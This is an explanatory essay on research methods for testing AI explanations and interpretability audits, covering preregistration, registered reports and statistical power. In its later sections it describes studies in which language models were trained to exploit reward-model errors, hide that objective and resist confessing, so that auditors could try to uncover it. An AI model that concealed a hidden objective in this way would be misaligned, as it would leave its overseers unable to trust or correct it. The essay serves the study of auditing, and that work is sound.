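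Public registries keep earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see what changed and when. Röder and Seiter (2025), in *The Impact of Explanatory Strategies on Employee Trust in Algorithmic Forecasts*, registered an online experiment with the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials. Participants play a store manager who receives an AI forecast of next month's sales, with or without an explanation, and can pay to ask a supervisor for advice. The current entry and the change log in AEA RCT Registry's *Explaining AI-Generated Information* show three versions, each with a different title:

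| | 14 August 2024 | 4 March 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned start | 16 August 2024 | 4 March 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
| Groups | Six | Three | Three |
| Predicted effect of explanations | More advice seeking if the forecast matches the manager's expectations, less if it does not | Less advice seeking, especially if the forecast is unexpected | Both less and more advice seeking, as separate hypotheses |
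| Secondary outcomes | Type of advice | Confidence, and weight given to the supervisor's and the AI's advice | Weight given to the AI's advice |

These revisions are not evidence of misconduct. The planned start moved each time, so every change may have come before data collection, and advice seeking remained the primary outcome throughout. The final version lists both directions, though, so any significant effect of explanations would match one of its hypotheses. That is fine for a two-sided test, but a later paper could not legitimately present either direction as a successful prediction. A reader who saw only that paper could not tell that both directions had been registered.

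The entry also has gaps. It plans for 540 participants but leaves the field for the minimum detectable effect blank, although readers can calculate it from the sample size. With three groups of 180, the study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in the share of people who ask for advice, if roughly half do. The public entry mentions exclusions for failed attention checks but gives no rule for them, and it doesn't specify a statistical test.

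Andor (2026) plans a larger experiment, *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, to test with 9,000 respondents whether explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's choice between lotteries. The researchers submitted their registry entry one day before the planned start, and it appeared four weeks later. The minimum detectable effect is again blank and the analysis plan is not public, so readers can confirm that a plan exists but cannot yet check what it commits the researchers to.

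### When a study departs from its plan

Plans often run into unforeseen problems. FORRT, a network that promotes open research practices, advises that deviating from a plan is fine as long as researchers list every change and explain how it affected the results. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) nearly meets this standard. Its 114 participants watched readings from four simulated drones and clicked on values that had become critical. One group heard full spoken alerts, such as "drone 3, battery low", and the other heard alerts from an AI planner that left out details people could fill in from an earlier briefing.

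Das and colleagues list every analysis in an appendix, from registered tests to later additions, and give the original prediction beside the result. People with the planner detected more problems, as predicted, and did so sooner. Das and colleagues had also expected the planner to help most after a detailed briefing, but it helped more after a sparse one, and they report that the prediction failed.

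They also used a different exclusion rule from the registered one, so they repeated the main tests on the two groups of data that the registration had specified. The p-value for detection was 0.0032 in the paper, and 0.0030 and 0.0008 in the repeated tests, so readers can rule out the new exclusion rule as the cause of the result.

The ratings show why corrections for multiple tests matter. Participants rated the assistant on nine further items, and the difference on one of them ("told me what I needed") had a p-value of 0.016, which would look like a finding on its own. After the registered correction for nine tests, the p-value rose to 0.148.

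Open reporting also lets readers disagree with a paper's conclusions. Das and colleagues conclude that people understood shortened alerts "almost as reliably" as full ones. They base this on a different coding from the one they registered, and they write that the registered coding gives the same conclusion. With the coding they used, people resolved 2.6 percentage points fewer of the shortened alerts (interval 0.4 to 4.9). With the registered coding, the odds of resolving a shortened alert were 71% lower (interval 50% to 84%). If people resolved 97% of the full alerts, for example, they would have resolved only about 90% of the shortened ones. People did worse with shortened alerts under both codings, but "almost as reliably" is a claim of near-equivalence, and the appendix lists no margin for it.

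### How a registered report works

With an ordinary preregistration, nobody has to approve the plan or compare it with the finished paper. A registered report adds both steps. *Reviewer and Author Guidelines*, a template that journals can adapt, describes the procedure:

1. The authors submit an introduction, methods, planned analyses and any pilot data. This is Stage 1. A planning table links each question to a hypothesis, a sample size, an analysis and an interpretation for each possible result.
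2. Editors reject plans with serious gaps. Reviewers then judge whether the question matters, whether the hypotheses make sense and whether the study could answer the question.
3. If the plan passes, the journal grants *in-principle acceptance*, a commitment to publish the article if the authors carry out the plan. The authors place the approved plan in a public registry, where they can keep it private until the study is finished.
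4. The authors collect the data. If something has to change, they must consult the editor before data collection ends. Minor changes may be acceptable, but a substantial one requires a new submission.
5. The authors add the results and discussion. This is Stage 2. They report every registered analysis and put unplanned ones in a separate section. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the data support the conclusions, but they may not reject an article because its results are null or unexciting.
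6. If the authors withdraw, the journal publishes a short notice with the abstract and the reason, so the study does not disappear.

Some of the template's rules address problems from earlier sections. Every planned test must have at least 90% power to detect the smallest plausible or meaningful effect. In the worked example, this raises the sample needed to detect a five-point benefit from 99 to 132 people per group. Detecting Haag's average benefit would take about 2,600 per group. The template also lists planning to infer "no effect" from a non-significant result as a common reason for immediate rejection. Authors who want to claim no effect have to plan an equivalence test or a Bayesian alternative.

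Authors also have to include *positive controls* or other quality checks, or explain why they cannot. A positive control tests for an effect that should certainly appear if the study works. For example, a study of explanations could include a few outputs whose explanations plainly reveal an error. If people who see the explanations catch no more of these errors than the AI-only group, they probably didn't read the explanations, and a null result on the other outputs would be weak evidence that explanations don't help.

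### Do registered reports change what gets published?

In-principle acceptance mainly counters *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to prefer significant results and of researchers to leave nonsignificant ones unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each test explanations with 50 people per group, and the true benefit equals Haag's average of about 1.1 points. Around seven teams will get a significant result, nearly all of them with an apparent benefit of at least 4.9 points. If only those seven studies are published, readers will see consistent evidence of a large benefit, even if every team followed a perfect preregistration.

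Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology's very high rate of positive results is hard to reconcile with its low statistical power. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. Replications also suggest that the published rate is too high. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that replicated psychology studies, 97% of which had originally reported significant results. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large.

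*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. With only 71 registered reports, the 44% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is small compared with the 52-point gap.

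It is less clear how much of that gap comes from the format itself, because researchers were not randomly assigned to it. They may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as earlier findings they expect not to replicate, and those hypotheses would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced publication bias and fewer false positives only a "plausible factor". The 96% is also not typical of every field. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 55.5% of sports science articles with a hypothesis supported it, although only 10% of the articles in the sample were preregistered.

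Most scientists expect every true effect in parapsychology to be zero. In *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples of the format, 8.4% of 131 parapsychology tests in registered reports were significant (interval 4% to 17%), compared with 28.4% of 232 in other papers. The 8.4% is compatible with the 5% that chance alone would produce. If the effects are indeed zero, the 28.4% suggests how many false positives a field can publish without this safeguard.

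The evidence for ordinary preregistration is more mixed. *Preregistration in practice* summarises a study in which 64% of preregistered articles had positive results, compared with 79% of others, and the median effect was less than half as large (0.16 against 0.36). However, that study counted registered reports as preregistered, and *Preregistration in practice* did not find a lower share of positive results among preregistered studies in its own comparison. This makes sense, since a preregistered study with a null result can still go unpublished.

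### Registered reports on AI explanations and advice

Registered reports on AI explanations appear to be very rare. One on a related topic is under way at *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, which accepts the format only in its department for human-centred information systems. The journal's *Registered Reports* page lists only one accepted plan, dated January 2025. In it, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues propose an online programming experiment on how people respond to bad advice from generative AI. They expect people who know more about AI to follow the advice less while it is wrong, but to follow relatively more of it in later tasks. The journal has committed to publishing the results even if this prediction fails.

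Other journals could accept a user study of explanations as a registered report. Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, counted more than 140 journals that accepted registered reports, including the broad-scope journals *Royal Society Open Science* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Practical routes to preregistration* puts the number at over 300. But much interpretability research appears at conferences, which usually review finished papers. Vaccaro recommends that conferences ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. She also suggests separate tracks for preregistered studies.

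### Objections and replies

**Plans can be vague, and nobody may check them.** This objection is fair, because both registry entries above leave important choices open. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* adds that deviations from an ordinary preregistration can be hard to spot, whereas the reviewers of a registered report see both the plan and the finished article. Preregistration therefore adds confidence only if the plan is public and specific and the paper reports any deviations from it.

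**Researchers can run an experiment, find an effect and then register the analysis that produced it.** The risk is greatest with AI agents, where a repeat may cost a dollar and take half a minute. With human participants, the cost of recruitment already discourages secret trial runs. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is worthwhile for experiments with AI agents because cheap repeats remove the natural limit on searching for a good result, though some researchers conclude that it is pointless there. She concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but a false statement about piloting is riskier for them than saying nothing.

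**Preregistration and registered reports both allow unplanned analyses, as long as researchers label them.** Baer and colleagues preregistered their experiment on flawed heatmaps, then found in exploratory analyses that people's self-ratings tracked their actual accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Because these analyses are labelled exploratory, readers know to treat the finding as a promising idea for the next study. Registered reports also don't seem to be less original than other articles. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 similar articles. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty.

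**Conference deadlines leave no time for the review that registered reports require before data collection.** This is worst for junior researchers who need publications soon, although they also benefit from the format because a null result can no longer prevent publication. Ordinary preregistration doesn't need anyone's approval, so deadlines are a poor reason to skip it.

**The model may be out of date before the review ends.** The best public AI models change within months, and providers sometimes alter a model without changing its name. Researchers can keep the experiment stable by saving the outputs and explanations in advance, or by using an open-weight model whose exact version anyone can download, but neither keeps it current. An older model may be good enough for studying how people use a type of explanation, but the delay could make a study of whether a tool helps people audit the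 newest systems much less useful. In that case, the plan can give a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one, such as "the highest-scoring open-weight model on a stated benchmark on the day that recruitment starts". Vaccaro's template allows such conditional decisions if researchers write them down beforehand.

### Weak tasks and small samples

Even a perfectly preregistered study can be uninformative if its sample is too small. According to *Preregistration in practice*, one earlier comparison found that 72% of preregistered studies explained their sample size, compared with 29% of others, but the studies with explanations did not have larger samples. Preregistering a study with 20 people per group rules out some misleading analyses but does not narrow the confidence interval.

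Reviewers of registered reports can reject small samples, but they cannot foresee every failure. Field and colleagues used a registered report to test whether researchers put more trust in preregistered findings. Participants read about a fictional study that was preregistered, a registered report or neither, and rated how much they trusted it. A pilot study had produced very strong evidence that preregistration raises trust. The planned minimum for the main study was 480 people, and 654 completed it. But 68% of them failed the checks on whether they had taken in key details of the description. That left 209 people across six conditions, and the results were inconclusive.

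The plan could not ensure that participants noticed the one sentence that differed between conditions. People could just as easily skim or ignore explanations, so a team should pilot the task before registering the plan. The registered report did ensure that the failure became public. With an ordinary journal, the researchers might have been tempted to relax the exclusion rule until the result became clear, or might never have published the study.

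## What can audits by a few expert teams, or by AI agents, show?

Few people have the expertise to audit a language model with interpretability tools, and a single audit can take them days. They cannot audit the same model twice, because they may know the answer after the first attempt. Human tests of auditing tools therefore have only a handful of participants, fewer than most of the user studies in earlier sections. Researchers increasingly use AI agents instead of people. Agents can repeat an audit thousands of times, but all of those audits may cover only a few models.

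### Three successes in four audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game that Anthropic ran to practise such audits. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed error was preferring recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to conceal why it did so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

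Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors. Some teams could use sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that split a model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings.

| Team | Access | Sparse autoencoders | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
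|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model and training data | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and training data | No | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams had the training data, in which about one in 10,000 documents was an invented text about reward models. Finding those documents was decisive for each team. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies.

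The game is therefore mainly a comparison of audits with and without training data, and provides little evidence about interpretability. Team 3 succeeded without sparse autoencoders, in fewer hours than Team 2 took with them. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the text that Team 1's auditor had typed, led to the same documents. But they found other cases in which sparse autoencoders worked and the search did not.

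### How small is too small for a p-value?

If access to the training data made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the only team without the data. This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and no result from comparing three teams with one can give a p-value below 0.25. For sparse autoencoders, the p-value is 0.5, because two of the four teams did not have them.

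The next table gives the lowest p-value each design can reach. The last column applies if the tool has a very large benefit, with 80% of teams succeeding with it and 20% without it.

| Teams with and without the tool | Lowest one-sided p-value | Chance of p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | None |
| 2 and 2 | 1/6 = 0.17 | None |
| 3 and 3 | 1/20 = 0.05 | None |
| 4 and 4 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 17% |
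| 5 and 5 | 1/252 = 0.004 | 38% |
| 10 and 10 | below 0.00001 | 81% |

With four teams in each group, one team that goes against the pattern raises the p-value to 0.07. Detecting a benefit of 60 percentage points with 80% power takes about 20 teams in total. At the average of 28 hours per team in Anthropic's game, 20 teams would need around 560 hours of specialists' time.

Even the p-value of 0.25 overstates the evidence. An exact test assumes that access was assigned to teams at random, whereas Marks and colleagues report that the teams differed in size and background. The number of teams also changed during the game. Anthropic had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member found the documents in 90 minutes, so the organisers split the team in two to let the others continue. With the three teams originally planned, the lowest possible p-value would have been one in three.

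### What one success establishes

A single success is enough to show that something is possible, even without a comparison group or a p-value. Before the game, nobody knew whether auditors could uncover an objective that a model had learned to conceal, and three teams showed that they could. Team 3 did so without sparse autoencoders, so such an audit doesn't require them.

Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, so the rate remains almost unknown. It would also apply only to models like this one, whose training data happened to contain an explanation of the fault. Chance also affected how some teams succeeded. Team 3, for example, first found the invented documents by searching for a fictional person's name that kept recurring in them, though it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

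A failure shows even less. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calls training data "crucial" in the game because the team without it failed. But Marks and colleagues believe that team could have succeeded by questioning the model, and AI agents later found the same objective without the data. The summary is more careful about interpretability, advising against strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and leaving open whether interpretability helps in real audits.

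### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent does not remember its previous audit, so researchers can run it on the same model repeatedly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* to compare 13 sets of tools. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour by two methods, example conversations and invented documents about the model, and combined each method with each of two kinds of training against confessing, which produced 56 models.

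The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in 12 of the 13 it also had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if another AI judged that any of them matched the implanted behaviour. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 per model.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The next table compares this rate with the rates for five of the tools. The first interval treats all 896 runs as independent. The second treats only the 14 behaviours as independent and assumes that a tool's benefit has a standard deviation of 20 points across them.

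| Tool | Success rate | Difference from chat alone (points) | 95% interval, runs as units | 95% interval, behaviours as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% | +22.5 | +18 to +27 | +11 to +34 |
| Imitated user messages with generated prompts | 53.2% | +17.7 | +13 to +22 | +6 to +29 |
| Forced openings with generated prompts | 51.6% | +16.1 | +12 to +21 | +5 to +28 |
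| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | −4.6 | −9.0 to −0.2 | −16 to +7 |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 | −17 to −9 | −25 to −2 |

With the three best tools, a second AI writes many prompts and the agent reads the model's responses, so these tools don't examine the model's internals. Their advantage holds even with the wider intervals. For the best tool, the interval would include zero only if the benefit varied by about 39 points or more between behaviours.

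The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the stronger training, and their average effect across all four types of model was close to zero.

Some of the apparent benefit may come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and six of those are among the 14 models on which the interpretability tools did best. Their main example of a useful interpretability tool also comes from one of the 12, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded on it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The one-sided p-value is about 0.008, but there were 672 such comparisons, each between one tool and chat alone on a single model. Chance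 could produce about five gaps this extreme in a tool's favour.

Success rates also don't count false alarms. An agent can list nine wrong guesses along with a correct one and still succeed. Every model in the benchmark has an implanted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Why thousands of runs can give false precision

Repeated runs show how reliably an agent finds one behaviour in one model. They do not show how well a tool works on other behaviours, just as extra participants cannot make up for a small sample of test items. The right unit depends on the claim:

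| Claim | Independent unit | Number in AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds this behaviour in this model | Run | 16 per model and tool |
| The tool helps with hidden behaviours in general | Behaviour | 14 |
| The tool helps however the behaviour arose | Way of implanting it | 2 |
| The tool helps on other language models | Base model | 1 |
| The tool helps other auditors | Type of auditor | 1 |

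The result for Petri's transcripts depends on the unit of analysis. With runs as units, the transcripts significantly lower the agent's success rate. But their effect differed greatly between the two behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. The agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without, a change of +38 percentage points. It detected concern about animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without, a change of −36 points. Even if the other 12 behaviours had all changed by the same amount, the standard deviation between behaviours would be nearly 15 points. The interval for the average change would then run from −13 to +4 points, so these results can't establish whether Petri would help or hinder the agent on a new set of behaviours.

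The way the researchers implanted a behaviour mattered even more. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents but only about 31% on models trained on conversations. If the faults of future models arise in some other way, neither figure is a good forecast of the tool's success rate, even with many more runs.

Models made by the same process can also share an accidental flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models sometimes continued a conversation by writing the user's next message. Of the 2,240 audit transcripts they flagged for this, 2,235 involved models with the stronger training against confessing. A single error in the data for that training caused the problem. They corrected it, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. If they had missed the error, it could have distorted results for up to half of the benchmark at once.

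### A positive result from one model

A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of copies of a language model. One describes the model's internal activity at a given word in plain text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA to AI agents auditing the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agents found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Without the NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

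Distinguishing 13% from 3% with 80% power takes roughly 110 runs per condition, which is easy with agents. A thousand runs would narrow the confidence interval around 13% to between 11% and 15%. But every run uses the same model, hidden objective and trained NLA, so the sample size is one for the claim that NLAs help to audit models in general.

The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack, because they trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model errors. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the reward models behind them. An auditor without that knowledge might have picked the later layer and missed the reward models.

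The grading is a smaller concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an existing AI grader gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a rule that credited it. The change was reasonable, and they checked the grader against their own judgement of 22 reports before using it unchanged for all runs. But the added rule favours the kind of tool they were testing, so comparing results with and without it would be more convincing.

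The benefit of NLAs also depends on which data the agent can search. NLAs raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the part containing the invented documents, since those agents usually found the documents almost at once. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their auditing tests improved early in an NLA's training, but long training made some results worse. A fair test therefore has to fix the version of the NLA in advance, as in a preregistered study.

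### "No uplift" without a margin

The August 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools, including NLAs, on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After CHIVE renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

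An AI agent then estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour, using either the original conversation alone or the conversation and one of the tools. The study scores these estimates by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen edit that changes the behaviour above a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

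| Tool | Change in AUROC from reading the conversation alone (about 0.81) |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle (answers questions about internal activity) | −0.005 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.012 |
| Sparse autoencoder | −0.005 |

These results come from 1,294 claims about edits to Gemma's prompts. The paper concludes that the tools provide no uplift, because every 95% interval includes zero. It does not set a margin for how much uplift would matter or print the limits of the intervals.

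Readers can estimate the intervals for the tools from another comparison in the same paper, which covers 1,497 claims and has an interval from −0.021 to +0.020. If the intervals for the tools are about as wide, they exclude any improvement greater than about 0.02. Each investigation contributed up to four claims, and it is unclear from the paper whether the intervals account for this. In the worst case, with four interchangeable claims per investigation, the true intervals would be twice as wide and the upper limit would be about 0.04.

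This null result is much more informative than most in earlier sections because it rules out a large benefit on this task. Whether it rules out a useful benefit depends on the equivalence margin, which the paper does not state. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a specially trained model "slightly" exceeded a reference by 0.015 (interval 0.002 to 0.027). An improvement of that size was evidently worth mentioning, and the data on the tools cannot exclude it.

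The tools did change individual answers. With the NLA, the agent predicted less often that an edit would matter. It correctly identified 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73% without the tool, and 81% of the edits that did not matter, up from 74%. Total accuracy hardly changed because the two kinds of edit were about equally common. An auditor who mainly needed to find real causes would have done worse with the tool.

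This null result is compatible with the positive one for NLAs. An implanted objective can show up inside the model as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as reward models when the user asks for a recipe. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the agent has to work out which part of the prompt matters. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Three people worked on both the NLA paper and the CHIVE study, so bias against the tool is unlikely to explain the null result.

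In a summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers apply their findings to Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In these cards, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to support claims about what a model believed or intended. Most of the case studies include no comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so they cannot show how much the tools added. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

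### Do results with agents carry over to people?

None of these three agent studies had people perform the same task, so they cannot show whether a tool would help or hinder human auditors as much as it did the agents. There are reasons to expect the effects to differ.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given. In AuditBench, agents with the basic text-completion tool did not use it at all in two-thirds of runs. A specialist trained with a tool would probably use it more, and so could benefit from one that looked useless in the benchmark. But people may be worse than agents at some tasks, such as reading thousands of words of noisy output without losing concentration.

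A tool's measured effect can depend on which agent uses it. In the CHIVE study, the NLA barely affected predictions by Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but it lowered the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.79 to 0.65. The claims and the tool were the same, so the difference came from the agent. Human auditors might respond like any of these models or like none of them. A laboratory could also report only the agent that makes its tool look best, a risk that Vaccaro's tests of anchoring illustrate.

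An explanation can help one reader and mislead another. The CHIVE researchers trained two models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models of varying ability. The explanations improved the weakest readers' predictions but misled the strongest, which had predicted well without them. Before this training, the models' explanations helped none of the readers. Hong and Roth, however, found that people predicted a model's answers better when they saw its explanations. The tasks were too different to attribute the contrast to the readers, but it is a reason for caution about substituting agents for people.

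A study to validate agents as substitutes for people would give both the same task, with and without a tool, and compare how much the tool helps each. Comparing overall accuracy is not enough, because agents could match people's average score and still respond differently to the tool. In the worked example, even if the agents' benefit were known almost exactly and the true human benefit were identical, showing that the two differ by less than five points would take 108 people per group. Testing whether people gain five points from the tool takes 99 per group, so validating agents for one tool doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

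Validating AI agents against people is worthwhile only if researchers can then rely on agents to evaluate later tools without testing people again. Each tool is one independent test of whether agents can substitute for people, so agreement on one or two tools would be weak evidence. Until researchers have compared people and agents on a varied set of tools, agents are most useful for choosing which tools to test with people.

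### Getting more from the auditors available

*Human uplift studies*, which test whether access to AI improves human performance, face many of the same problems. For example, a study might test whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies. The median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size has at least 80% power only for effects of 0.53 standard deviations or more.

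The interviews dealt with other threats to these studies. Paskov and colleagues left out statistical problems as a category because the experts' difficulties concerned what the studies measured and how far the results applied. Several of those difficulties would also affect a human audit:

- **The AI system may change during the study.** Paskov and colleagues propose versioned snapshots, so that every participant works with the same system. An audit would need to freeze the tool as well as the target model.
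- **Participants differ in their skill with AI.** Training everybody beforehand reduces the differences. Without it, a comparison of sparse autoencoders with ordinary search may mostly measure who has used sparse autoencoders before.
- **The comparison group is hard to define.** Auditors without the tool might use AI agents of their own, and the benefit would then depend on how good those agents are. Shared conventions for control groups would make studies comparable.
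- **Information can leak between groups.** Anthropic's organisers dealt with this when they separated the auditor who had found the answer, and anyone who had seen it, from the rest of the team.
- **People may try harder because they expect a new tool to work.** A placebo version could test for this. With an NLA, for instance, the comparison group could receive descriptions taken from an unrelated conversation.

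A crossover design would make better use of scarce teams. Each team audits two models with different hidden objectives, one with the tool and one without. The order and which model is paired with the tool are randomized. Only teams that succeed on exactly one model provide evidence about the tool. If success rates are again 80% and 20%, and a team's two results are independent, 12 teams give about 83% power. They would perform 24 audits, compared with 20 audits by 20 teams in separate groups, so the design needs fewer specialists but doesn't save hours. What a team learns in its first audit could also affect its second, because a team that solves the first by searching the training data will start there in the next.

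Laboratories could also combine small studies if they followed the same protocol. Paskov and colleagues recommend standardised task libraries, which would let several groups use comparable tasks and measures. Suppose two laboratories each randomly assign two teams to the tool and two to the comparison group. Neither can get a p-value below 1/6 alone, but if every team with the tool does better than every comparison team in both laboratories, the combined p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. Five studies of this size would supply the 20 teams that a single laboratory would struggle to recruit. If each laboratory used its own target model, the combined result would also be based on five hidden objectives instead of one.

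Secrecy hinders this kind of cooperation. Researchers on 3 of the 16 studies did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons, and only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company. Paskov and colleagues suggest common rules for handling sensitive information. For a combined analysis, laboratories would need to report every audit they started, which condition each team was in and whether the team succeeded, but they would not have to reveal their models or describe the hidden objectives.
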